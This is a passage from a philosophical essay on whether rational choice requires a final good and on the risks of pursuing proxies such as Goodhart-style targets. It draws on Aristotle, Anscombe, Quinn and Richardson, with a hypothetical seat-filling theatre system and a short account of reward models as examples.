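# Rational choice without a specified final good, and what happens when a proxy is pursued without its purpose

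## Final goods, proxies and the two questions

Practical reason is reasoning that ends in a decision or an action, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it needs an ultimate aim. Economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied a related problem. People steer organisations and machines by proxies, numbers that stand in for what they care about, and these can diverge from the things they represent. Both problems arise when somebody sets a target without saying what it is for. Can an agent (a person, organisation or machine that selects among courses of action) choose rationally when nobody has specified a final good for it, meaning one ultimate thing that everything else is for? And what happens when the agent pursues a proxy without any account of what the proxy is supposed to achieve?

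### The theatre

Suppose a theatre has 400 seats and, on most nights, an audience of about 240. It gives an automated system control of ticket prices and the programme, and tells it to fill the seats. The system tries different changes and keeps those that raise attendance. It sells the back rows for very little an hour before the show, drops the new plays that draw 150 people, and books tribute bands. After a year, average attendance is 390 a night.

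A new trustee asks the manager what full seats are for. The manager answers that a play needs people watching it, so the aim is to get their attention. The trustee asks what the attention is for, and the manager says that people who give their attention to a good play go home satisfied. When the trustee asks what satisfaction is for, the manager hesitates. She could say that satisfied people come back, but that returns her to full seats. She could say that a satisfying evening is worth having for its own sake. But she doubts that this is the whole purpose, because the theatre once staged a harrowing play about a local mining disaster that hardly anyone enjoyed, and she would stage it again. She thinks the theatre has a purpose, or perhaps several, that nobody has ever written down.

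Her word "satisfaction" is also ambiguous. It can mean a feeling that people report, or it can mean that a preference is fulfilled, so that things are as the person wanted, whether or not the person feels anything about it or even knows. Suppose a man buys a ticket to the mining play because he wants to hear what the survivors really said. The playwright invented the speeches, but the programme note claims they are real, and the man goes home moved and gives the evening five stars. He reports high satisfaction although his preference is unfulfilled. In another production the actors do speak the survivors' words, as one survivor's daughter hoped they would, but she has emigrated and never hears of it. Her preference is fulfilled without her feeling anything about it. A questionnaire in the foyer records only what people report, which can differ from what they feel about the play because they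 are being polite or are annoyed about something else. If the theatre told its system to raise satisfaction, the survey score would be the available measure, and the theatre would end up pursuing reported feeling without anyone having decided to.

### Kinds of end

The trustee's questions follow a chain of ends, which are linked in different ways. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) illustrates the differences with a two-mile run. For somebody who runs just to be out running, the run is a *final end*, sought for its own sake. For somebody who runs to be healthy, it is an *instrumental end*, sought because it helps to bring about a further end. For somebody who runs to get some aerobic exercise, it is a *constitutive end*, because the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. A constitutive end can be a way of doing something, as putting on a suit is a way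 of being well dressed, or a part of it, as putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit. An end can belong to more than one category, since a person may run both for the pleasure of it and for health. Schmidtz also uses "end" descriptively, for what people do pursue, so calling something an end doesn't mean recommending it.

In the theatre, full seats are instrumental to attention. A person in a seat will probably watch the play, but may be asleep or sheltering from the rain. Being absorbed in a play is a large part of enjoying it, so attention looks like a constitutive end of satisfaction, at least where satisfaction means a feeling. As Schmidtz notes, we test an instrumental end by asking whether pursuing it helps to secure the further end, and a constitutive end by asking whether pursuing it amounts to pursuing the further end. The theatre could apply the first test by counting how many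 people in the audience are asleep. Neither test applies to the last end in the chain, because there is no further end to test it against.

A *final good* is a single final end for the sake of which everything else is sought. Somebody who cares about friends, music and honest work, each for its own sake and none for the sake of another, has three final ends but no final good. The manager's hesitation could therefore mean that the theatre has a final good she cannot put into words, several final ends with nothing above them, or a chain that loops and has no last link.

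### Purposes and proxies

A target's *purpose* is whatever people set the target up to serve. It need not be a final good. Attention would be the purpose of the seat target even though the manager wants attention for the sake of something else, and she can know that purpose without knowing what she ultimately wants attention for.

A *proxy* is a measurable target that people use in place of a purpose that is hard to measure or state. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each number is related to what matters but leaves some of it out. Neth says that using proxies is not necessarily a mistake, because they let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. A theatre, for example, can count its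 audience every night for free, but nobody has a comparable count of how many evenings were worthwhile.

An *unexplained proxy* is one that an agent receives or holds without any account of its purpose. The theatre's system has such a proxy. A newly hired assistant given the same three words, "fill the seats", would be much better off, because she has been to theatres and can guess why they want audiences. So whether a proxy is unexplained depends on what other information the agent has, as well as on the wording of the instruction.

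### Goodhart's law

The standard caution about proxies is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this wording. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to her *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on auditing British universities, and reports that she wrote it about examination performance. According to McIntyre (2000), who collected the law's various forms, Strathern was following Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

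Goodhart's own version of the law first appeared in a paper on British monetary management that he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, according to a bibliography from the bank. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In *Whither Now?* (1997), a memoir of his career, Goodhart calls the law a "jocular footnote" and remembers it in slightly stronger terms, as the claim that a regularity will collapse, not just tend to, once a government relies on it.

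The footnote was based on a real breakdown. In 1970 Goodhart and his colleagues had estimated the British demand for money, the relation between how much money people hold and their incomes and interest rates. It looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader total that includes interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since changes in interest rates would be enough to keep money growth steady if the relation held. The limits were lifted in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the £M3 relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, though the M1 relation held. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of rules, after which banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing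 money and depositing it again. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

This history is evidence against one popular reading of the law, that measurement itself causes the trouble. FORRT's entry explains the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, where measurement disturbs the thing measured. But the Bank also measured M1, which stayed predictable. £M3 differed because policy relied on it, under new rules that gave banks reasons to act differently. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one pattern across a set of countries in three turbulent years, 1972 to 1974. It doesn't show that every target must become unreliable in the same way.

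Goodhart's law also differs from *proxy failure*, Neth's term for cases in which raising a proxy eventually harms its purpose. A measure can stop being informative without any such harm, as an example in Goodhart's memoir shows. The Thatcher government, elected in 1979, made a published target for £M3 the centrepiece of its plan against inflation. In the summer of 1980 the Bank lifted a remaining control on deposits, having forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2 per cent in the month. It rose by nearly 5 per cent and kept growing fast. Officials waited anxiously for years for inflation to follow, but although the target had been missed, inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted. Goodhart attributes this to high interest rates, a strong pound and a hard line with the unions. Ministers and officials knew what the target was for, and they gradually moved away from it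 and began watching several measures of money at once. An agent pursuing the £M3 target without knowing its purpose would have had every reason to raise interest rates again in the middle of a sharp recession.

### Terms from machine learning

In computer science, an *objective function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that a machine can rank outcomes. The theatre's objective function is the number of occupied seats over a season. Two seasons that fill the same number of seats therefore rank equally, even if audiences enjoy one more than the other. In formal work on proxies, Neth contrasts such a function with *true utility*, which ranks states of the world by everything that matters, whether or not anyone can write that function down.

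*Optimisation* is any process that searches for, or moves towards, states that score higher on a given target. It requires no understanding, so trying ticket prices at random and keeping the better ones counts. Neth quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. The theatre's system got rid of new plays without being instructed to, because they took up evenings that tribute bands could fill and nothing in the objective counted in their favour. Whether this leaves things worse overall depends on the case.

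In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a number, called the *reward*, that depends on how things turned out. A training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Engineers choose the source of the reward, such as a game score, a program that checks whether code runs, or a seat count. Reward is primarily an input to training. The definition leaves open whether the trained system ends up aiming at reward or at something that merely went along with reward during training.

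Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text, and no simple formula measures whether a piece of text is helpful. So developers ask people. In a common arrangement, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. People cannot rate the enormous number of answers that training requires, and developers therefore train a second system, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer *A* a score *r(A)*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is

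1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead means *A* should win about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before. This setup has a chain of proxies much like the theatre's. The score stands in for the ratings, the ratings for what the raters think, and what the raters think for the quality of the answer.

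### Why one answer does not settle the other

Whether rational choice requires a final good is a separate question from what happens when an agent pursues a proxy whose purpose hasn't been explained. Even if a rational agent must have a final good, an agent with only a proxy would not necessarily go wrong, and pursuing a proxy could still do harm even if no final good is needed.

An old argument holds that rational choice requires a specified final good, because all wanting would be pointless if each end were wanted only for the sake of another. If so, the theatre could meet the requirement by declaring full seats to be the system's final good. The system would then count as a rational chooser, but it would book exactly the same tribute bands. The lack of a final good also wouldn't show that the seat target does damage. With 160 seats empty every night, there may be plenty of room for improvement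 before filling them starts to harm anything the theatre cares about. In Neth's model, too, maximising a proxy can leave things better than at the start, even when the result falls short of the best available.

Suppose that rational choice does not require a specified final good. The manager can then decide sensibly between a new play and a Christmas show with several considerations in view and no single good above them. That would vindicate her but do little for the system, which has no information about why the theatre wants people in the seats. If half the audience slept through the second act, the manager would count the evening a failure, but the system's objective would still score it as a full house. Proving that the system chooses consistently would not help, because a system can be perfectly consistent in pursuing only filled seats. Decision theorists have shown that an agent whose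 preferences obey certain axioms acts as though it were maximising some utility function, but, as Neth points out, the axioms do not restrict what that function is.

An agent may also need much less than a final good to notice that a proxy is failing. Officials at the Bank of England could come to doubt £M3 without any view about the ultimate aim of human life, or even of economic policy, because they knew the target's immediate purpose, which was to bring down inflation.

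## Does rational choice need a final good?

The best-known argument that choice needs a final good comes near the start of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle first points out that some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves generalship. People pursue the ends of the lower craft for the sake of the ends of the higher one. He then gives the argument in a single sentence, and scholars still disagree about what he meant it to prove.

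### Aristotle's argument

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. We choose some things for the sake of other things.
2. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never stop, and our desire would be empty.
3. So there is something that we do not choose for the sake of anything else.
4. If there is an end that we want for itself, and we want everything else for the sake of it, then that end is the chief good.

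The regress argument assumes that an instrumental end gets its appeal from whatever it leads to. Suppose the theatre's manager wanted full seats only for the attention, attention only for the satisfaction, satisfaction only for the theatre's reputation, and so on for ever. She would never arrive at anything she cared about, like a man who can exchange his cheque only for another cheque. Aristotle adds that knowing the chief good would help us to live well, as a target helps archers.

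Many philosophers have taken the sentence for a proof that a chief good exists, and a bad one. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, made the accusation in section 21 of *Intention* (1957), her short book about what it is to do something on purpose. She thought Aristotle had moved from "all chains of means and ends must stop somewhere" to "there is somewhere that all chains must stop". Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift, and Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates it with families. All fathers have a child, but there is no one child that all fathers have. If *Pxy* means that we pursue *x* for the sake of *y*, the two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

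∀*x* ∃*y* *Pxy* (for every *x*, there is some *y* for whose sake we pursue it)

∃*y* ∀*x* *Pxy* (there is some *y* for whose sake we pursue every *x*)

The manager sells cheap tickets so that people can have a good evening, and she repairs the stage lift so that nobody gets crushed. These two chains of reasons end in different purposes.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005) quotes J. L. Ackrill, who thought the only natural reading of the sentence is that Aristotle offers the regress as proof that one end stands above all the others. On that reading the proof fails, but Ackrill thought the regress would otherwise have no purpose in the sentence. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (Hardie 1965) had already pointed to the word "if". On Hardie's reading, Aristotle doesn't claim to prove that we desire only one thing for itself.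 He says that if there were such an end, it would be the chief good, and knowing it would help us. The regress shows only that if we desire some things for the sake of others, we must desire something for itself.

Vranas, building on a neglected 1981 paper by Wedin, answers Ackrill by showing what the regress adds to the conditional. An end is *universal* if we pursue every end for its sake. Suppose *a* is a universal end and there is at least one end we don't pursue for the sake of any other. That end must be *a*, because we pursue all the others for the sake of *a*. And *a* must be the only universal end, because if there were another, *b*, we would pursue *a* for the sake of *b*. Without the regress, there might have been several universal ends, each pursued for the sake of the others, and it would be odd to call any of them *the* best good.

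This makes the sentence coherent, but less useful for showing that we need a final good. Aristotle is then assuming that a universal end exists, and the regress shows only that the end is unique if it exists.

### Some end, one end, or an end known in advance

The claim that rational choice needs a final good could mean that it needs at least one final end, that it needs a single final end for everything, or that the chooser must be able to specify this end before choosing. Some of these claims are much better supported by the evidence than others.

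Aristotle's regress is a good argument that reasoned choice needs at least one final end, but it has a gap. Vranas points out that a chain of ends can be finite and still have no last link, if we pursue *a* for *b*, *b* for *c*, and *c* for *a*. The theatre manager came close to describing such a loop when she said that satisfied people come back and fill the seats. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, reply that a person in such a loop could get everything she desires and still gain nothing she really wants, since she wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that the person might also want something in the loop for its own sake. The manager, for example, might value a satisfying evening both for itself and because it brings people back.

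Vranas's answer defeats Aristotle's inference because it describes a chooser whose every end serves a further one. But it does not show that a chooser needs no final end. A final end is valued for itself but can also be useful, and the manager's loop contains one. If she valued nothing in the loop for itself, it would be as pointless as the endless chain.

People also do some things for no reason at all. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations*, a discussion of Anscombe, mentions sticking out one's tongue at one's hostess and rapping one's knuckles on a gong. Anscombe allows for such actions, but according to Millgram's *The Intention of Intention* (2026), she also argues that "no reason" can't be the final answer for most of what a person does. So the need for a final end applies to actions done for reasons, which are the kind at issue when we ask whether a choice is rational.

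The regress argument does not support the claim that we need one final end for everything. Aristotle gives that claim some separate support by arguing that the other pursuits fall under political science. Vranas shows that if every chain of pursuits led up to one ruling pursuit, and that pursuit had a single end wanted for itself, the end would be universal. But it is hard to believe that people's lives are organised like this. The manager would have to be learning Italian and running the theatre for the sake of some common project. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference abstract, argues that even Aristotle accepted that there might be several separate hierarchies of purposes, each with its own highest good.

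Aristotle did think that happiness unifies our ends in a looser way. He says that we choose honour, pleasure, understanding and the virtues for themselves and also for the sake of happiness. Vranas explains why this is consistent, using C. D. C. Reeve's example of a cellist who plays for the sake of playing and also to contribute to a string quartet. A person could therefore have many final ends that all contribute to one happy life. But she doesn't need to accept this claim about how her ends fit together to choose well between two plays. Having a single end wouldn't guarantee that she could choose, since she might not be able to tell which play would serve it better. When her final ends conflict, she needs a way to rank her options, and that need not be a final good.

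A requirement to specify the end in advance is even harder to defend. Aristotle's comparison with archers suggests that it helps to know what you are aiming at, and Hardie takes Aristotle to be saying no more than that, but this doesn't make it necessary. People often work out what they want while deciding, and they recognise things as worthwhile that none of their earlier descriptions would have covered. The manager had no formula that picked out the mining play before she read the script, but when she read it she saw that it was worth staging.

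That defence depends on her being able to see such things, however, which the seat-filling system can't do.

### The saucer of mud

If choice needs only some final end, that end could be full seats. The regress argument requires only that the chain reach something we want for itself, whatever that is. Anscombe, however, did limit what that final end could be.

Anscombe's method in *Intention* is to keep asking an agent "Why?". In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump, and he works the pump to send poisoned water to a house. He wants to kill the people in the house, who belong to the government, and so change the regime. Each answer describes a wider action that includes the previous one. He also hopes that all this will lead to a utopia, but he has no idea how it would. Millgram explains that Anscombe treats this hope as part of what the man sees in the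 enterprise, not as a further thing he is doing.

When the "in order to" answers run out, Anscombe expects a different kind of answer, a *desirability characterisation*, which describes the thing wanted in a way that shows what the person finds good about it. In Millgram's example, a man is queuing to get a ticket so that he can ride a roller coaster, and he wants to ride it because it is fun. Fun is what makes the ride worth wanting, not something he will go on to do afterwards. Anyone who asks why he would want to have fun hasn't understood the answer, but we can still ask what sort of fun it is, and he might say that it is thrilling.

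Suppose a man says that he wants a saucer of mud. He doesn't want it for anything, and he can't say what would be good about having it. Anscombe thinks the word "want" has then lost its sense, and that if he insists, we need to know "what the having amounts to". If he had said that the smell reminds him of the river where he grew up, we would understand why he wants it.

This is a much weaker demand than requiring a final good. As Gosling reads her, Anscombe accepts many characterisations, such as "it's pleasant" and "it's healthy", and doesn't think that they reduce to one another or that any one of them has to be present. Her view is usually taken as a version of the older doctrine that we desire things "under the guise of the good", meaning that we see something good in whatever we desire. *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate, explains that "good" is only a placeholder here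 for more specific ideas, including the agreeable, the beautiful and the lesser evil. The doctrine doesn't say that one desire underlies all the others.

The seat-filling system seems to fail even this weaker test. It dropped the new plays because tribute bands fill more seats, but nothing in the system explains what is good about filling seats, although the manager could explain it.

In *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, Lenman (2005) argues that Anscombe conflates two kinds of unintelligibility. Sometimes we can't tell what a person wants, and sometimes we can't see why anyone would want it. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank, and "I want a saucer of mud" is unclear because we have no familiar setting for it. But if a man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what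 he wants, though not why. Lenman concludes that the man is weird but that his words still make sense.

Lenman seems to be right about this, and the theatre's system illustrates it. Its target is clearer than most human wants, since anyone can count occupied seats, but there is no account of why a full seat matters. A precise target can hide that gap, because people who have stated exactly what they want may feel that they have already explained why they want it.

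Anscombe might also deny that her question "Why?" applies to the system. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates the "Why?" that asks for somebody's reasons from the "Why?" that asks for a cause, as when we ask why a leaf fell off a tree. If the system only keeps changes that raised attendance, then "because attendance rose the last time" may give only a cause.

### Goals that people simply accept

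Gosling doubts that reasoning has to end where Anscombe says it does. In one of his examples, a man who loves his food becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable. He asks for a nut cutlet "because it's healthy", but he wants healthy food only for the pleasure of it. Anyone who stopped asking why at that answer would mistake him for a hypochondriac. So an answer that would satisfy most listeners may not be where the man's own reasoning starts.

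Another example is a tourist searching a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He has never thought about what he wants breakfast for. He might agree that it is enjoyable, or that it keeps you going through the morning, but neither was his reason for setting out. To him, breakfast is just something one has. His search for a restaurant is still an ordinary piece of practical reasoning.

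Gosling imagines a population with two ultimate goals, preserving life and extending knowledge, and a firm rule that knowledge comes first. These people plan, justify lesser goals by greater ones and settle conflicts between them. They have no vocabulary of attraction or revulsion, and if asked what life and knowledge are for, they can say only that there is no further purpose. Gosling admits that these people are rather chilling and that one is tempted to call them machines, but he says that this is "just abuse". He sees no obvious reason to deny that they reason about what to do.

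This is a strong objection to the idea that every rational chooser must be able to say what is attractive about its final ends, but it gives less support for calling the seat-filling system rational than it might appear to. Gosling distinguishes a person who eats breakfast out of habit from one who has thought about it and given breakfast a settled priority in his life. Neither can say what breakfast is for, but the second has considered the question. Gosling's population is more like the second person, since its members use their two goals to judge all their others. The system has one goal, has never compared it with anything, and could not give it lower priority if it conflicted with something more important.

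### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, made a sharper case against unexplained goals in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993). He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The state consists only of this disposition, and he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn says the state might explain why he turned on a particular radio, but that it "does not make the act sensible".

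Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the radio man acts on his beliefs rather than by reflex. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives, so he can pursue his goal competently and weigh it against his other concerns. Smithies and Weiss ask whether he has any reason at all to turn on a radio, even one that other reasons easily outweigh. They mean a reason from his own point of view, given what he knows, and set aside reasons that only a better-informed observer could see.

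The seat-filling system closely resembles the radio man. It is disposed to raise a number and uses information to do so, but nothing in it represents the number as worth raising. The theatre may have excellent reasons to want full seats, so it may be good, up to a point, that the system fills them. But if Quinn is right, the disposition the theatre installed gives the system no reasons of its own, however skilfully the system acts on it.

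Quinn argues that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios because he does not think that doing so leads to something good or away from something bad. Several philosophers accept that something is missing but disagree with Quinn about what it is, and others think his example is misleading.

### Does a desire need backing?

The doctrine of the guise of the good would explain Quinn's verdict, because the radio man sees nothing good in what he is doing and so, on that doctrine, has no real desire to do it. But *The Guise of the Good* names Michael Stocker (1979) and David Velleman (1992) as influential critics of the doctrine, and everyday cases also raise difficulties for it. A toddler wants things long before she can think of them as worth wanting. A man who smashes a plate in a rage may see nothing good in a broken plate. A depressed woman may believe that a walk would do her good and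 still not want to go, which is a problem for those who also hold that we desire everything we see as good.

Defenders can reply that the toddler sees the biscuit in a favourable light even without the concept of goodness, and that the man with the plate finds some relief in smashing it. These replies save the doctrine by steadily weakening what "seeing as good" requires, and the phrase may end up meaning no more than "wanting". If the critics are right, the radio man can want to turn on radios without seeing any good in it. But that would not answer Quinn's question, which was whether wanting to turn them on gives him a reason to do so.

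The most direct argument that it might comes from *instrumentalism*, the view that reason can criticise our choice of means but not our ends, except where one end gets in the way of others. An instrumentalist has no grounds for telling the man with the mud that he ought to want something else. It seems to follow that a system that aims to fill seats, and does so efficiently, is as rational as anything can be.

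Whether it follows depends on what counts as an end. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defends a version of the theory in which acting rationally means looking after the things that are dear to us. Something is dear to a person if she would be pleased to bring it fully and vividly to mind. She needn't be thinking about it now. A plumber who is concentrating on a dripping tap still loves his children. Fehige adds refinements to deal with drugs, bad moods and the like, but desire remains a matter of feeling. So although instrumentalism restricts our ends less than other theories do, this version requires anything that has ends to be capable of pleasure. By this test the radio man has no desire to turn on radios, because the thought of a radio being on doesn't please him. Nor does the theatre's system desire full seats, unless the thought of a full house pleases it. An instrumentalist who counted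 every disposition to act as a desire would have to say that both the man and the system have these desires.

Smithies and Weiss reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that the radio man lacks felt attraction, and that he doesn't need Quinn's thought about goodness. If he felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake, they say, that would give him some reason to do it, even if he believed it was worthless. They accept that a man with a yen to drink a can of paint likewise has a reason to drink it, though his reasons against being sick vastly outweigh it. A mere compulsion doesn't count as attraction, because someone with an irresistible urge to vomit needn't find vomiting at all appealing.

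Their argument relies on a principle they call the reflective access constraint: you have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for you to believe, on reflection, that you have one. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing that counts in favour of turning on radios. He can only infer his disposition from his own behaviour, and the fact that he keeps doing something doesn't count in favour of doing it. But he could notice a feeling of attraction by introspection, and it would seem to him to count in favour of the act. They call a creature with our motives but no such feelings an *affective zombie*, and they think its motives would give it no reasons.

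The weak point is the principle itself, because someone who rejects it can say that the radio man has a reason he is in no position to recognise. Smithies and Weiss reply that you could then act rationally while reasonably believing that you have no good reason for what you are doing, which they find implausible. Gosling's population raises another problem for them. On their view, if its members are never disposed to feel attracted to anything, they have no reasons for their careful planning, whereas on Quinn's view they could have reasons as long as they believed that life and knowledge were good. Quinn's view seems more natural here, because people who can explain, compare and revise nearly everything they do look like reasoners, with or without feelings. But it is hard to be confident, since we have to imagine minds very unlike our own.

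Lenman objects to studying one strange desire on its own. Ordinary people have many desires, in stable patterns, and he thinks that what we call reasons arise from those patterns. A man turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He wants pleasure later as well as now, he would regret a joyless life, and he knows that other people don't much like joyless company. Together, these desires make his behaviour intelligible without any extra fact about what is good. Lenman contrasts him with a creature that only ever wants to go on eating plankton, and doubts that it would ever form the idea of a reason.

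On this account, the trouble with the seat-filling system is that it has no related goals, such as not boring people, keeping its good actors, or producing a season to be proud of in ten years' time. Giving it a grander final good would not help much, since it would still have only one goal. The manager has no final good that she can name, but she has many concerns that bear on one another, so she is better placed than the system to choose well.

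Being able to say something about the point of a goal also helps you judge ways of pursuing it. Millgram, criticising philosophers who can't explain why their problems matter, remarks that if you don't know why you are taking up a problem, you don't know what counts as a better or worse solution to it. Similarly, if you don't know why you want to fill a theatre, you don't know what counts as a better or worse way to fill it.

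## Reasoning about which ends to have

The trustee asks the manager to state the theatre's purpose in one line, and after a week she writes "serve the town". This is closer to what she cares about than a seat count, but it doesn't settle whether to book the tribute band or the new play, because supporters of either could say their choice serves the town. To decide, she has to reason about the end itself, which is impossible on one very common view of reason.

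### Reason as the choice of means

That view is instrumentalism, and Schmidtz opens his essay with Bertrand Russell's 1954 statement of it, that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". David Hume had called reason the slave of the passions two centuries earlier. Even Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and gives the example of a doctor, who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal.

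This view is appealing because the manager can test whether cheap tickets fill seats by selling some, but she cannot test in the same way whether full seats are worth wanting unless there are facts about value to discover. Many people who take their picture of the world from science doubt that such facts exist.

But matching means to ends settles less than Russell suggests. Suppose the manager intends to tour the nearby villages and realises that she needs to buy a van to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that it would be inconsistent to keep intending the tour while refusing to buy the van, but that she could restore consistency by buying the van or giving up the tour. She needs some further thought to choose between them. Russell's defenders can say that her other desires decide it, since she can compare the tour with everything else she wants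 and do whatever best serves her desires as a whole. Decision theorists make this precise by having her maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

That calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes, but many of our main aims are too vague to provide one. The same article gives the examples of wanting to succeed in a career and to be loyal to one's friends. People can want both without being clear about what either would take. They have to make an aim more definite before they can use it to rank outcomes, and doing so seems to be a kind of reasoning distinct from finding means and from maximising.

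### Finding out what would count

Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, claimed the opposite of what Aristotle seems to say. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, takes him to hold that all truly practical reasoning is about ends, because which means would achieve an end is a question of fact. An engineer can tell the manager what a safe stage lift costs, but the manager still has to deliberate about whether to cancel the youth theatre's summer term to pay for it, which is a question about how much each of the two ends matters.

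This is a good description of most hard decisions, but a follower of Hume could accept it, because she already had both ends before she started deliberating. To deliberate in Kolnai's sense, an agent has to know that the means will sacrifice something that matters, and the seat-filling system lacks this knowledge. It could cancel the youth theatre to free an evening for a tribute band, and the only loss in its calculation would be the seats that the children's parents used to fill.

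Vague ends raise a further problem, which David Wiggins found in Aristotle. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) argues that the Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "things towards the end" and covers two kinds of thing. One is a cause, as a cloak is a means of keeping warm because it causes warmth. The other is a constitutive end, such as the two-mile run that is itself the exercise. Wiggins applies this second kind to vague ends, where the hard part is often to find out what would count as achieving the end. The doctor may not wonder whether to heal, but she may wonder what healing amounts to when her patient is dying. Wiggins says that Aristotle thought of this as an intellectual problem for practical wisdom.

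A goal can be too indefinite to act on. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, the French government and its contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the paper until the seat arrived, with no changes or stops on the way. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines a commuter who hears this and says "we should build it!" Millgram thinks the right answer is "build what?" Nobody can invite bids for a part until somebody has decided what to build, and that decision is still part of settling what they want.

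The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman say that most of our goals are vague in this way. When someone writes a book, for example, it is vague both what counts as good enough and how long is too long. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, replies that it would be strange to aim for a vague level of "good enough", and that interests like avoiding pain are matters of degree, so less pain is simply better. This may well be right about books and pain, but "serve the town better" doesn't yet give the manager a scale. She can't tell which of two seasons serves the town better until she knows whether she is serving it by amusing it or by remembering its dead.

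One objection to Wiggins is that he, like many others, has misread Aristotle. Cammack (2013) argues in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* that if deciding what counts as the end were deliberation about means, "deliberation about ends" would refer to nothing, and Aristotle would have had no reason to keep denying that it happens. She adds that when Aristotle works out what happiness is, he uses verbs for searching and defining, never the verb for deliberating, which he reserves for things in our power to do or not do. Cammack still thinks that we can reason about our ends and denies only that this reasoning is deliberation, so even if she is right about Aristotle, her argument does not support Russell.

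Schmidtz's objection matters more here. He argues that choosing a constitutive end doesn't put the further end in question, since we can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise. This seems right when the further end is definite. When it is vague, the two questions partly merge, because a theatre manager who decides that serving the town means amusing it now has a different end from one who decides that it means remembering its dead. Still, neither has asked whether the theatre should serve the town at all.

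### Three drafts of a purpose

Henry Richardson developed Wiggins's idea into a method. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book on reasoning about final ends, Richardson (1994) presents specification as an alternative both to deducing actions from a rule and to looking for means. Specification works because the ends we start with needn't be universal. One exception refutes a universal premise such as "every act that serves the town is to be done". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives a non-universal example, "one should normally help those in dire need", which is useless for strict deduction but useful in ordinary thinking. The manager can therefore add a condition to "serve the town" without admitting that she was wrong to accept that end.

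Anybody can add conditions to an end, so the method needs a way to tell good conditions from arbitrary ones. Richardson had argued in his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that we should specify an end so that it fits as well as possible with all our other ends, and that a trained perception of the situation will help us notice what those other ends are.

The manager's first draft is "serve the town by putting on what most people here will pay to see". Its merits are that it respects people's own choices and pays the actors. But it would have excluded the mining play, and she is more certain that she was right to stage that play than she is of any general statement about theatres, so she keeps that judgment and drops the draft. Richardson has an argument for this kind of reasoning, which Garver sets out in a review of the book. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick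 assumed that our firmest starting points must also be our most general ones. Richardson replies that firmness and generality are separate features, and that some of the judgments we hold most firmly are about particular cases.

Her second draft is "serve the town by staging plays about its own life". The mining play now fits, but applying the draft to next year's programme would cut the Christmas show, which is how most children in the town first see the inside of a theatre. She had never listed introducing children to theatre among her aims, and notices it only because the draft would end it. Then a script arrives about the foreman many people blamed for the disaster. The play is good and fits the draft, but the foreman's widow still lives two streets away, and the manager pictures her waiting for a bus beside the poster.

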